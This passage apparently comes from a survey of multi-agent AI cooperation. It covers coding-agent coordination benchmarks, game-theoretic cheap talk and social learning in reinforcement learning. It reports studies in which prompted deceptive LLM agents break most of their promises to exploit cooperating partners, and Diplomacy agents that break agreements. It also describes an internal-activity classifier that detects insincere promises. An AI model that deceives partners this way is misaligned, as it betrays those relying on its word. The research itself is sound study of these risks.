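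Newer models have reduced the gap mainly with the help of shared files. A developer on the project, ProKil (2026), in *docs*, tested GPT-5.5 on 50 of the tasks, and CooperBench (2026) later published results for the full set:

| GPT-5.5 | 50 tasks | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 48% | 56% |
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | Not tested |
| Two agents, messages and shared code | 56% | 51% |
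| Lead and member with task list and shared folder | 62% | 61% |

Sharing code brought pairs to about the level of a single agent. Which of the two did better varied from run to run, so the small differences mean little. Results were somewhat better when a lead agent combined both agents' work. Removing the shared folder from this arrangement cut success on the 50 tasks from 62% to about 30%. Neither set of results includes GPT-5.5 pairs with no channel, so the results don't show whether the messages themselves helped.

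Some of the benchmark's tasks may be faulty. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of the 652 as broken. But the gap also appeared on 47 tasks they considered valid, where a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded on 26 and a pair succeeded on 13.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder benchmark, with 50 pairs of requests that called for competing edits to the same code and 35 pairs whose parts had to connect through a shared interface. The agents worked for separate users, but one program could satisfy both users.

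| Claude Opus 4.8 | Competing edits | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

For competing edits, the channel raised the number of successful pairs from 8 to 10. The best version, which gave agents separate inboxes and required them to agree on each change before continuing, reached 32%. Most of the remaining gap closed when the researchers gave each agent the other's full request, which the agents could have sent each other in their first messages. But these agents were also told to solve both problems together, so the extra information may not explain the whole improvement.

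### Private information worth sharing

Communication helps little when agents can work separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They could coordinate on a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. Anthropic compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

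With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the 45 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The 45 agents therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of their flaws lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within those directories, the two groups found a similar number per token.

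Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the approaches complemented each other. The agents on the forum also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. This may have helped, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the forum from that of their freedom to choose where to search. A fairer test would give both groups the same code and number of tokens, but give only one group the forum.

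Groups have more to gain when no agent can reach the right answer alone. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. Agents either didn't mention their private facts or didn't press them once the group was leaning the other way. They had no conflict of interest, and neither did the agents in Yadav and colleagues' revenue experiment that withheld help without gaining from it.

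Agents can also share the wrong summary of what they know. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance that the right one arrived at 50%. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can settle the question by exchanging the connector types. In 60 cases of this kind, which also involved other specifications, forwarding the specifications gave the correct answer every time, compared with 44 times for combining the agents' probabilities.

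An agent can choose better what to send if the receiver first says what it needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table and another needed a single entry from it. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent first said which entry it needed. They answered 74 correctly when the first agent had to send what it could without knowing which entry was needed. Asking no longer helped when small tables were written in a compact code, because the whole table then fitted into one message. With a table of 1,024 entries and a higher limit, the larger Qwen model received the whole table but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when given more room to reason.

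In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), agents post to a message board without being told to. But extra messages may only repeat what the recipient will learn anyway. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested working guidelines that raised messages per task from 7–9 to 11–17. Two of the three models did no better with the guidelines, and the weakest did 4.4 to 7.1 points worse. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's results.

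### Timing and follow-through

Messages help most when agents depend on one another from moment to moment. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), some tasks require two agents to act in the same step or complete successive actions within a short time. Removing communication harmed this kind of coordination but had a small and inconsistent effect on general progress. *MECoBench* (2026) found that agents in simulated physical environments also did worse without messages, especially on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps and in larger teams.

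Coding agents often read each other's messages too late. Most of Mediratta and colleagues' agents sent a message before they began editing, but they mainly checked for replies at the start and end of their turn. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only 21–23% before their first edit, by which time they had often committed to a design. In Khatua and colleagues' tests, pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, against 51.5% for other pairs. The association held at almost every level of task difficulty, though the pairs that planned early may also have been better organised in other ways.

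Even a message that arrives in time can fail to change the recipient's behaviour. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by hand. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its work, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. Its partner couldn't see its copy of the code, and so couldn't check a claim that the work was finished. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions.

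Claude Opus 4.8 was better at discussing the right subject. In Mediratta and colleagues' study, 88% of its pairs with competing edits discussed the disputed code and 59% reached a concrete agreement. Some of these still failed because an agent changed variable names or formatting along the way, or because each agent left the merging to the other. When the agents knew each other's requests, pairs that made one agent responsible for the disputed code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for other pairs.

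An agent can make its promises easier to keep by giving its partner an automatic check to run. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), one agent finished its feature and handed over such a check, which the next agent had to keep passing while it added its own feature. On 14 tasks where the second agent often broke the first one's work, the number of successes rose from 5 to 8. On two other sets, where this was less of a problem, there was one fewer success in each set with the checks. The samples are too small to show how large any benefit is, but all three extra successes came from preventing the failure that the checks were designed to catch.

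Du and colleagues built a system that enforces agreements among a team of agents. The agents proposed rules, such as requiring a review before any change to a shared interface, and the system assigned the reviews and blocked changes that broke the rules. On 47 CooperBench tasks, a pair of Claude Opus 4.6 agents succeeded 13 times without the system and 28 times with it. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra, new teams' programs passed 25.4% of their tests when the teams inherited no rules, 34.6% when they could read an earlier team's rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced those rules. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from enforcement is 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points, so enforcement probably helped, but possibly by very little.

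## Communication among agents with conflicting interests

Agents that share a reward have no reason to mislead one another. When each has its own reward, an agent may gain by sending a false message, so the listener has to judge whether to believe it. With cheap talk, the listener cannot verify the message.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever it expects its partner to do. Both agents therefore defect after any conversation, and each gets 1. A promise to cooperate also carries no information. An agent that plans to defect gets 3 if its partner cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, so it too has a reason to promise cooperation.

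Belief does matter in the Stag Hunt from the opening section, where mutual cooperation pays 4 and an agent should cooperate if it thinks its partner will do so more than half the time. If the listener believes a promise to hunt, the speaker does best to keep it, because hunting then pays 4 and defecting pays 3. But the promise doesn't prove that the speaker will hunt, since an agent that has decided to defect also gains if its partner hunts, getting 3 instead of 1. In the Stag Hunt that Wang and colleagues used to study gifts, foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does, so a forager gains nothing by lying and a promise to hunt is easier to believe.

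### A shared signal in Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight.

| | Agent 2 swerves | Agent 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent 1 goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each agent's best choice is the opposite of the other's. The game has two equilibria in which one agent swerves and the other goes straight, for a total payoff of 9. In a third, both choose at random. If agent 2 swerves with probability p, agent 1 earns an average of 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p by swerving and 7p by going straight. These are equal when p = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so both agents swerve with this probability and each earns 4.67 on average. The total is 9.33, even though the agents crash one time in nine.

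Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates how much a shared random signal can add. Before the game, a device selects "both swerve" with probability 1/2, "only agent 1 swerves" with probability 1/4, or "only agent 2 swerves" with probability 1/4. It then sends each agent only that agent's own action.

An agent that hears "straight" knows that the other will swerve, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. For an agent that hears "swerve", the chance that the other will also swerve is 2/3. Obeying earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 on average, and going straight earns 7 × 2/3 = 4.67. Neither agent can gain by disobeying, and the average total rises to 10.5. Full cooperation would give 12, but a device that always recommended swerving would fail, because each agent would go straight if it knew that the other would swerve.

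The signal works only because each agent hears its own part and not the other's. If both heard the whole draw, each would go straight whenever the device picked "both swerve". A public coin toss to decide who swerves would be stable, but the total would be only 9. Two agents that talk directly have the same problem, because both hear everything that is said. They may agree on who swerves, although each would prefer it to be the other, but talking can't raise their average total above 9.33. To do better, they need a device or a third party that both trust. Neither would help in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where an agent always gains by ignoring a recommendation to cooperate.

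### How conflict limits what agents can say

The economists Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that messages become less precise as interests diverge. In their model, a sender sees a number θ, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a listener, who then chooses a number y. The listener's loss is (y − θ)² and the sender's is (y − θ − b)², so the sender always wants y to be b higher than the listener does. For example, an agent at the river in Cleanup might know how much cleaning is needed and want the others to do slightly more than that.

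Exact reporting is not stable in this model. Suppose b = 0.1 and the listener believes whatever it hears. The sender then reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.4. If the listener learns to subtract 0.1, the sender gains by exaggerating further.

Rough messages can survive. Suppose the sender says "low" when θ is below some boundary a and "high" otherwise. The listener's best response is the midpoint of the range it hears about, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. When θ is exactly at the boundary, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred choice, a + b, has to lie halfway between the two responses:

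a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, "low" means that θ is below 0.3, and the listener chooses y = 0.15 after hearing "low" and y = 0.65 after hearing "high". If θ is 0.2, the sender would prefer y = 0.3. It still says "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

An equilibrium can support N different messages only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

| Difference in aims, b | Most messages in equilibrium |
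|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

With only one message, the agents are babbling. A channel with more capacity doesn't help, since conflict of interest sets the limit.

This limit hurts the sender too. With b = 0.1 and two messages, the average loss is 0.031 for the listener and 0.041 for the sender. If the sender could prove that its reports were exact, the listener's loss would be 0 and the sender's would be 0.01. A biased agent can therefore benefit from letting others check what it says.

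Most earlier experiments had found that selfish learners did not use cheap talk. One was a negotiation study by Cao and colleagues, which varied both the rewards and the communication channel. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) studied partly conflicting interests, using a game with an adjustable degree of conflict. The listener picked a point on a circle, and the speaker and listener wanted points separated by a fixed angle. At 0° their interests coincided, and at 180° they were opposed. Standard learning algorithms produced communication between partly opposed agents, but the messages carried less information as the angle grew, and almost none from 120° onwards.

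If the sender reveals nothing, the listener picks at random and lands 90° from the sender's target on average. If the sender reveals everything, the listener picks its own target, and its distance from the sender's target is the angle between the two. Complete honesty is therefore better for the sender than silence only when that angle is below 90°.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguished communication from manipulation, in which the sender gains from the channel at the listener's expense. Lowe and colleagues' test for positive listening can't separate the two, because a lie can change a listener's behaviour as much as the truth can. In a bargaining game, an agent that would win without talking hid its proposals.

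### Rewarding influence

Even where honest messages would benefit both sides, selfish learners can stay stuck in babbling. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get them out of it by paying each agent for messages that changed what others did. For one listener, the influence of a message m is

c = Σ_a P(a | m) log₂ [P(a | m) / P(a)],

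where P(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after that message, and P(a) is the average of this probability over all the messages the sender might have sent. If the sender uses two messages equally often, and the listener cleans 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other, each message has an influence of 0.53 bits. If the listener ignores the messages, their influence is 0.

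In Cleanup and Harvest, selfish agents given an extra reward for influencing others through their messages learned faster, and for most of training they had a higher collective return than agents that learned their messages from the game's reward alone. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the messages only on the influence reward. Without that reward, listeners showed almost no sign of responding to messages. Each result comes from five runs with the best settings found.

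An agent could gain influence by misleading others. Jaques and colleagues argued that this was unlikely with a separate message channel, because listeners learned how to act only from their own game reward and could ignore unhelpful messages. Listeners seemed selective, since influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Across 100 training settings, agents that responded more to messages also earned more game reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, though agents that learned better in general might both listen more and earn more.

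Agents also found ways to communicate without a message channel. When Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents in Cleanup for influencing one another through ordinary actions, one agent learned to walk only when it was going for an apple. A second agent that saw it walking could tell that there was an apple outside its own field of view. In another version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to estimate its influence. That version needs no access to other agents' networks or rewards, so it would suit agents with separate owners better than most social preferences do.

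The influence reward makes useful communication easier to reach, but Garrido-Merchán points out that babbling remains an equilibrium. If a listener ignores every message, no message has any influence, and the speaker has no reason to prefer one over another. Rewarding influence also changes the agents' incentives. A selfish agent that tells a rival where the apples are may get fewer apples itself, and the extra reward can make up for that loss. The experiments therefore don't show that selfish agents will communicate when given only a channel.

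### Promises and lies among language models

LLM agents can make promises in plain language from the first round. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested whether this helps when actions sometimes go wrong. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and its partner scored 0. Each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, so about one round in five contained at least one mistake. After choosing a move, each agent could write one sentence for its partner to read before the next round.

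Prompts gave each agent one of three hidden characters. Neutral agents maximised their own payoff, benevolent agents avoided deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents had instructions to mislead for their own benefit. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

Messages helped neutral agents recover from mistakes. After both agents had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. In one game without messages, two neutral agents retaliated out of step with each other until both stopped cooperating for the last ten rounds. In a game with messages, a pair that had defected for two rounds told each other they wanted to cooperate again, and did so in the next round.

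These messages worked because they were mostly true. Neutral agents broke their word 1.1% of the time and benevolent agents never did. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, but they were following instructions to deceive, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model lies by default. A neutral agent's message carried 0.49 bits of information about its next move, compared with 0.02 bits for a deceptive agent's message.

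In the prisoner's dilemma, the lies benefited the liar only briefly, because the victim could stop cooperating. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used replicator dynamics to estimate which characters would survive in a population. A population of deceivers was stable in 26% of their resampled estimates when agents could not send messages. When they could, deceivers died out, and a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70% of the estimates.

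Lying brought much higher payoffs in a four-agent public goods game modelled on Cleanup. In each round, an agent either harvested a share of the apples or cleaned for no reward, and at least two agents had to clean to keep waste from building up. The researchers placed one newcomer among three agents of a different character. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Newcomer and hosts | Newcomer, silent | Newcomer, with messages | Each host, silent | Each host, with messages |
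|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Neutral among benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |
| Benevolent among deceptive | 1.86 | 0.79 | 2.64 | 3.32 |

Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. Their hosts cleaned more often when there were messages, which produced more apples for the deceiver to take. With three benevolent hosts, the group's total rose from 10.18 to 11.27, but the deceiver gained more than the whole increase, leaving the hosts worse off. The hosts could see who had harvested but couldn't keep that agent away from the apples. If they had stopped cleaning, they would have hurt themselves as well.

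Messages had the opposite effect on a neutral newcomer among benevolent hosts. Its payoff fell from 4.03 to 1.50 while the hosts' payoffs rose, so communication can protect a group from an agent that is selfish but honest. Communication didn't always help the group as a whole, because honest agents sometimes agreed to clean too much and left apples unpicked. All these figures come from one small model, and stronger models may behave differently.

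An older experiment, GovSim, removed conversation from a shared-resource game. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents catch fish from a lake that held up to 100 tons. The remaining fish doubled at the end of each month, up to that limit, so the agents could take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock. They chose their catches privately, then saw everyone's catch and discussed it. Two other scenarios used the same arithmetic with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

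Most models of the time quickly destroyed the shared resource. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. When Piatti and colleagues removed the agents' discussions for the four strongest models, overuse rose by 22%. In most discussions, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

It isn't clear how much of this benefit came from promises. Models that had to choose a catch on their own picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, so discussion may have helped simply by correcting their arithmetic. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much each agent could take without shrinking the resource if all took the same amount. This extended survival by an average of four months across the models tested, although it gave agents no new way to make or enforce promises.

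### What makes words credible

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes cheap talk as costless, non-binding and impossible to verify. Changing any of these properties or playing the game repeatedly can make messages more credible.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles a Stag Hunt, so conversation can help agents settle on cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested this with people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, which is above the 0.35 threshold beyond which grim trigger can sustain cooperation with the payoffs they used.

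People cooperated in 49% of rounds without conversation and in 84% when they could chat once before the game. Chatting before every round raised cooperation by less than one percentage point more. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when the partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. GPT-5.2 usually began by cooperating, with or without a chat, and rarely defected first, so one conversation might achieve less with a partner that was harder to trust.

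A threat of retaliation also has to take effect soon enough. Suppose an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma uses grim trigger but responds so late that a defector collects 3 for k rounds before its reward drops to 1. Cooperation is still worth more only if

γ^k > 1/2.

With γ = 0.8, the threat works if retaliation takes up to three rounds (0.8³ = 0.51) but fails if it takes four (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

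In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of LLM agents played for 60 seconds and could change their move every second, but each change took time to register and become visible. The agents exchanged no messages, so the experiment tested delayed retaliation rather than delayed conversation. Mutual cooperation fell sharply with delays of 5 or 10 seconds but partly recovered with delays of 15 or 20 seconds.

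Short delays gave an agent time to profit from defecting before its partner could respond. In one game, an agent took the lack of retaliation as patience and defected. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that longer delays also interrupted the chains of retaliation that followed, because the agents often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. A simple simulation reproduced the pattern. The researchers ran only ten games at each delay, and the recovery may depend on the forgiving personalities they gave the agents.

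Reputation extends the consequences of a lie beyond a single exchange. Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker that lies repeatedly loses influence over listeners, but note that this may not hold when agents meet only once. For reputation to work, agents must also be able to act on what they know. The hosts in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' public goods game had a record of who harvested, but no way to exclude the agent that harvested after promising to clean.

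Verification lets agents compare words with actions. In GovSim, the agents saw every catch before they talked, so nobody could hide having taken too much. If checks miss some broken promises, the penalty has to be larger. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, any penalty above 1 is enough to deter agents from breaking a promise if every broken promise is detected, as with an enforceable contract. If only half are detected, the penalty has to be above 2.

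For language models, a check might examine the agent's internal activity. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the deceptive agents' written reasoning didn't reveal whether they meant to keep a promise, but a classifier that used the model's internal activity separated sincere promises from insincere ones perfectly, though only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. The classifier used activity from the moment the model stated its move, so it may have detected the move and not the lie. Separate owners would also be unlikely to give one another this kind of access.

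A message can also be credible because sending it falsely reduces an agent's reward more than sending it truthfully. Suppose an agent gains a reward of 1 if others believe it is reliable, but sending the message reduces a reliable agent's reward by 0.5 and an unreliable agent's by 1.5. Only the reliable agent benefits from sending it.

Committing to a reporting rule in advance makes messages believable too, but not necessarily honest. In Garrido-Merchán's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 1/2. If a prosecutor commits to reporting every guilty defendant as guilty, along with three in seven of the innocent, half of those reported are guilty. The judge convicts them all, so 60% of defendants are convicted, compared with 30% if the prosecutor had reported only the guilty.

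The most direct remedy is to punish agents that break agreements. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022) using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and negotiate before moving simultaneously. Their agents made formal agreements about the next turn. To choose a proposal, an agent simulated how the game might go under different deals and looked for one that left both sides better off than no deal.

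When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't. When some agents could agree to a deal and break it on the next move, even simple versions of these agents won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

Kramár and colleagues next gave agents a tendency to retaliate against any player that broke an agreement. When most players did this, the simple deal-breakers won less often than agents that always kept their agreements. A deal-breaker that was optimised against such a population learned to break agreements only very rarely, though it still had a slight advantage. But retaliating put agents at a disadvantage, so the population was not completely stable. Agents that continued to learn could stop retaliating, which would make breaking agreements advantageous again.

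## Learning skills by observing other agents

An agent can also learn by watching others that send it no messages and gain nothing by helping it. In Cleanup, for example, an agent near the river can see another removing waste. If a group fails to cooperate because most members haven't discovered how to clean, watching one that has might solve the problem.

This kind of observation differs from imitation learning, in which a developer chooses a task, finds an expert and records what the expert saw and did at every step. Training then makes the learner more likely to take the expert's action in the same situation. An observer has no such record and sees the expert only from the outside, while the expert is in view. Because its reward depends on its own results, it can stop following an expert when following doesn't increase its reward, whereas an imitation learner reproduces whatever is in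 the recordings.

### Why ordinary learners miss an expert's cues

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that independent learners usually don't pick up the ability to learn from other agents by themselves. To explain why, they describe a task in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal behind it. Only reaching the goal earns a reward. A novice that acts at random will almost never open the door, but it may see an expert do so.

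Policy-gradient methods, a common family of learning rules, adjust the parameters θ of a policy in the direction

Σ_t R_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t),

where π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and R_t is the discounted reward the agent received from then on. The gradient points towards making that action more likely, and R_t determines how far the policy moves. If the novice doesn't reach the goal during the episode, every R_t is 0 and so is the whole sum. The novice has seen the door open, but its policy stays the same.

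Q-learning has a similar problem. After enough failures, all the novice's estimates are close to 0. When the novice sees the open door, the update rule sets the new estimate to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, which is about 0 + γ × 0 = 0. The network can therefore output 0 everywhere without learning to tell an open door from a closed one.

The argument applies only while rewards are missing. Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ordinary algorithm was enough in a game where the goal was in one of the eight corners of two rooms and a teacher knew which one. Learners that couldn't see the goal could find it by visiting the corners, so they received rewards and could learn that following the teacher brought them sooner. These learners reached the goal faster with the teacher present, while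 learners that could see the whole map and the goal did equally well with or without a teacher. The teacher had information that the learner lacked, whereas Ndousse and colleagues' experts had only greater skill.

### Learning to predict what happens next

Ndousse and colleagues' remedy gives the novice something to learn from before it earns any reward. The novice's network also has to predict its next observation, s_{t+1}, from the current one and its own action. Training reduces the average error of this prediction, ŝ_{t+1}:

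(1/T) Σ_t |s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}|.

When the expert unexpectedly opens the door, the network's prediction is wrong, and correcting the error changes layers that the policy also uses. To predict well, the network has to anticipate the expert's actions. The added loss makes the expert's behaviour easier for the policy to use, without rewarding copying. The ordinary reward determines whether the policy uses that behaviour.

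The main test was a game called Goal Cycle. An agent earns 1 for the first of three goals it reaches and 1 for each later goal it visits in the right order, but loses 1.5 for each goal it visits out of order. The goals look identical and the order is hidden, so after the first goal, a random choice between the other two earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 on average. An agent can work out the order from one attempt and use it to gain far more than 0.25 over a long episode, but a beginner hasn't learned to use that information, so it learns to stop after one goal. After that goal it receives no more rewards, so the zero-gradient argument applies to the rest of the episode.

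To train experts, the researchers started with a low penalty and gradually raised it. They also made each agent turn from red to blue as it earned rewards, so observers could see which agents were doing well.

With five training runs per condition, every agent that trained alone stopped after one goal, even with the prediction loss, and so did every agent that trained beside experts with no added loss. Learning to reconstruct the current observation also helped agents that trained beside experts, though less than learning to predict the next one. With both experts and the prediction loss, most runs ended with higher returns than the experts, while others failed to learn the task. The successful agents waited while an expert tried out the goals and incurred any penalties, then followed it once it had found the order. Being followed did not reduce the expert's rewards, since agents could walk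 through one another and each collected its own. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, agents explored for themselves and didn't rely on the experts.

The ability also transferred to new games. The researchers moved the trained agents, without further training, to a version with four goals and to two larger maps with walls, each with experts that knew the new game. The observers did better than agents trained alone or by imitation. The original three-goal experts scored far below zero in the four-goal game because they kept visiting goals in the wrong order. The imitation learners did worse than those experts in all three games. In the maze, the observers still did better than the other learners when the researchers added two agents that moved at random.

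Observers can become dependent on experts. In one run, an agent that could at first solve the three-goal game alone lost this ability after about 500,000 episodes with experts. When experts were absent, it stopped exploring. Ndousse and colleagues then continued its training with experts in only 25% of episodes. The agent learned to use experts when they were present, and it did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

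Borsa and colleagues saw the same dependence. Their learner could follow the teacher through a new map of nine rooms, but without a teacher it waited in its starting room. They then hid the teacher in 25% of cases, then 50%, 75% and finally 100%, which produced an agent that could manage alone.

### Remembering what the expert did

A more useful observer would watch an expert once and continue after it left, without any change to its network. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained agents at DeepMind to do this in a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with hills and obstacles. They measured success with a cultural transmission score,

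CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

Here E is the expert's score, and the A terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, absent throughout, or present for only the first half. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT of about 0. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing earns E with the expert present, 0 alone, and half of E when the expert leaves midway. Its CT is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that also continues perfectly after the expert leaves has a CT of 1.

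The agents needed several things to learn this:

- **An expert and a memory.** Without either, agents didn't solve even part of the task.
- **An attention loss.** During training, the network had to predict where the expert was relative to itself. Agents without this loss failed too.
- **Expert dropout.** The expert disappeared and reappeared during training episodes. Agents trained without these absences learned to follow sooner but couldn't continue alone.
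- **Varied tasks of rising difficulty.** Training made the worlds harder when the agent's CT was high and easier when it was low. In worlds with obstacles, agents trained on one fixed kind of task hardly learned.

When following recordings of a human player in open terrain, the best agent reached a CT of 0.85 on unfamiliar four-goal tasks but did less well with five goals. To check that the agent was using what the expert showed it, the researchers made both directions around the goals equally rewarding. In 1,000 trials, every complete circuit the agent made went in the direction the expert had chosen. The agent also copied mistakes. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route and left, the agent kept repeating it, probably because it had met only near-perfect experts in training.

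An agent that has learned from others can still have a low CT. In one small, simple world, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. CT later fell towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order by itself. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw agents learn to experiment this way only after they had learned from an expert.

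### An open world and simple copying rules

These methods may not carry over to richer environments. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested them in a game modelled on Minecraft, where agents gather materials, build tools and survive attacks. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each of 22 achievements. A new agent trained alongside experts that it could see all the time, only for the first 50 steps of each episode, or never.

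| What the new agent could see | Achievements, ordinary learning | Achievements, with Ndousse and colleagues' added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Experts for 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| No experts | 15.44 | Not tested |

The experts averaged 15.84. The resulting CT was −0.056 ± 0.083 without the added loss and −0.010 ± 0.080 with it, so seeing the experts did not measurably help.

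Ye and colleagues suggest that agents rarely stayed close enough to learn from one another. When they added a reward for staying close, the agents stayed closer but earned less from the game, because they explored less and gathered fewer resources. The scores also suggest a simpler explanation, that the agents had little to gain from watching experts. Agents that couldn't see the experts already scored 97% as much as the experts, so catching up completely would have given a CT of only (15.84 − 15.44)/15.84 = 0.025, far below the margin of error. The experiment shows that the observers didn't surpass their experts, unlike most observers in Goal Cycle, but it was a poor test of whether they could learn from them.

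Agents in this game did benefit from crafting tables that others had built. When four agents learned together from scratch, the agent using a table had built it itself less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. An agent that finds a table does not need to build one, and it can benefit this way without learning anything from the builder's behaviour.

*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to show that the way an agent copies affects what it retains. A learner searched a small maze for rewards, with an expert present for ten episodes and absent for the next ten. One copying rule drew learners towards the expert's position. Another added a bonus to the Q-value, or estimated value, of any action they saw the expert take. Keßler and colleagues combined each rule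 with ordinary Q-learning and, separately, with a method that also learns a map of the maze and uses it to practise with simulated moves.

While the expert was present, all these learners did better than learners on their own. Once it left, those that had followed its position without learning a map did worse than Q-learners that had never had an expert, because they had learned little about places off the expert's route. Followers with a map kept improving and eventually did best, while learners that had raised their estimates of the expert's actions held steady with or without a map. Following an expert is a good way to gather experience, but the learner needs a way to turn that experience into knowledge it can use elsewhere.

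### Voluntary message boards

LLM agents can share their findings in words, so an observer doesn't have to infer them from behaviour. Eichhorn and colleagues, in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, studied whether agents would share findings when each had only its own score to improve. They tested 13 models in groups of five copies. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could test each function on eight inputs of its choice. Perfect predictions scored 1, and always predicting zero scored about 0.5. The prompt included a note about a message board but didn't mention other agents or ask anyone to use the board.

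All five agents had the same eight functions, though nobody told them so. If they tested different inputs and pooled the results, each would have 40 observations of every function instead of 8. The table shows averages over ten runs for seven of the models.

| Model | Score without board | Change with board | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
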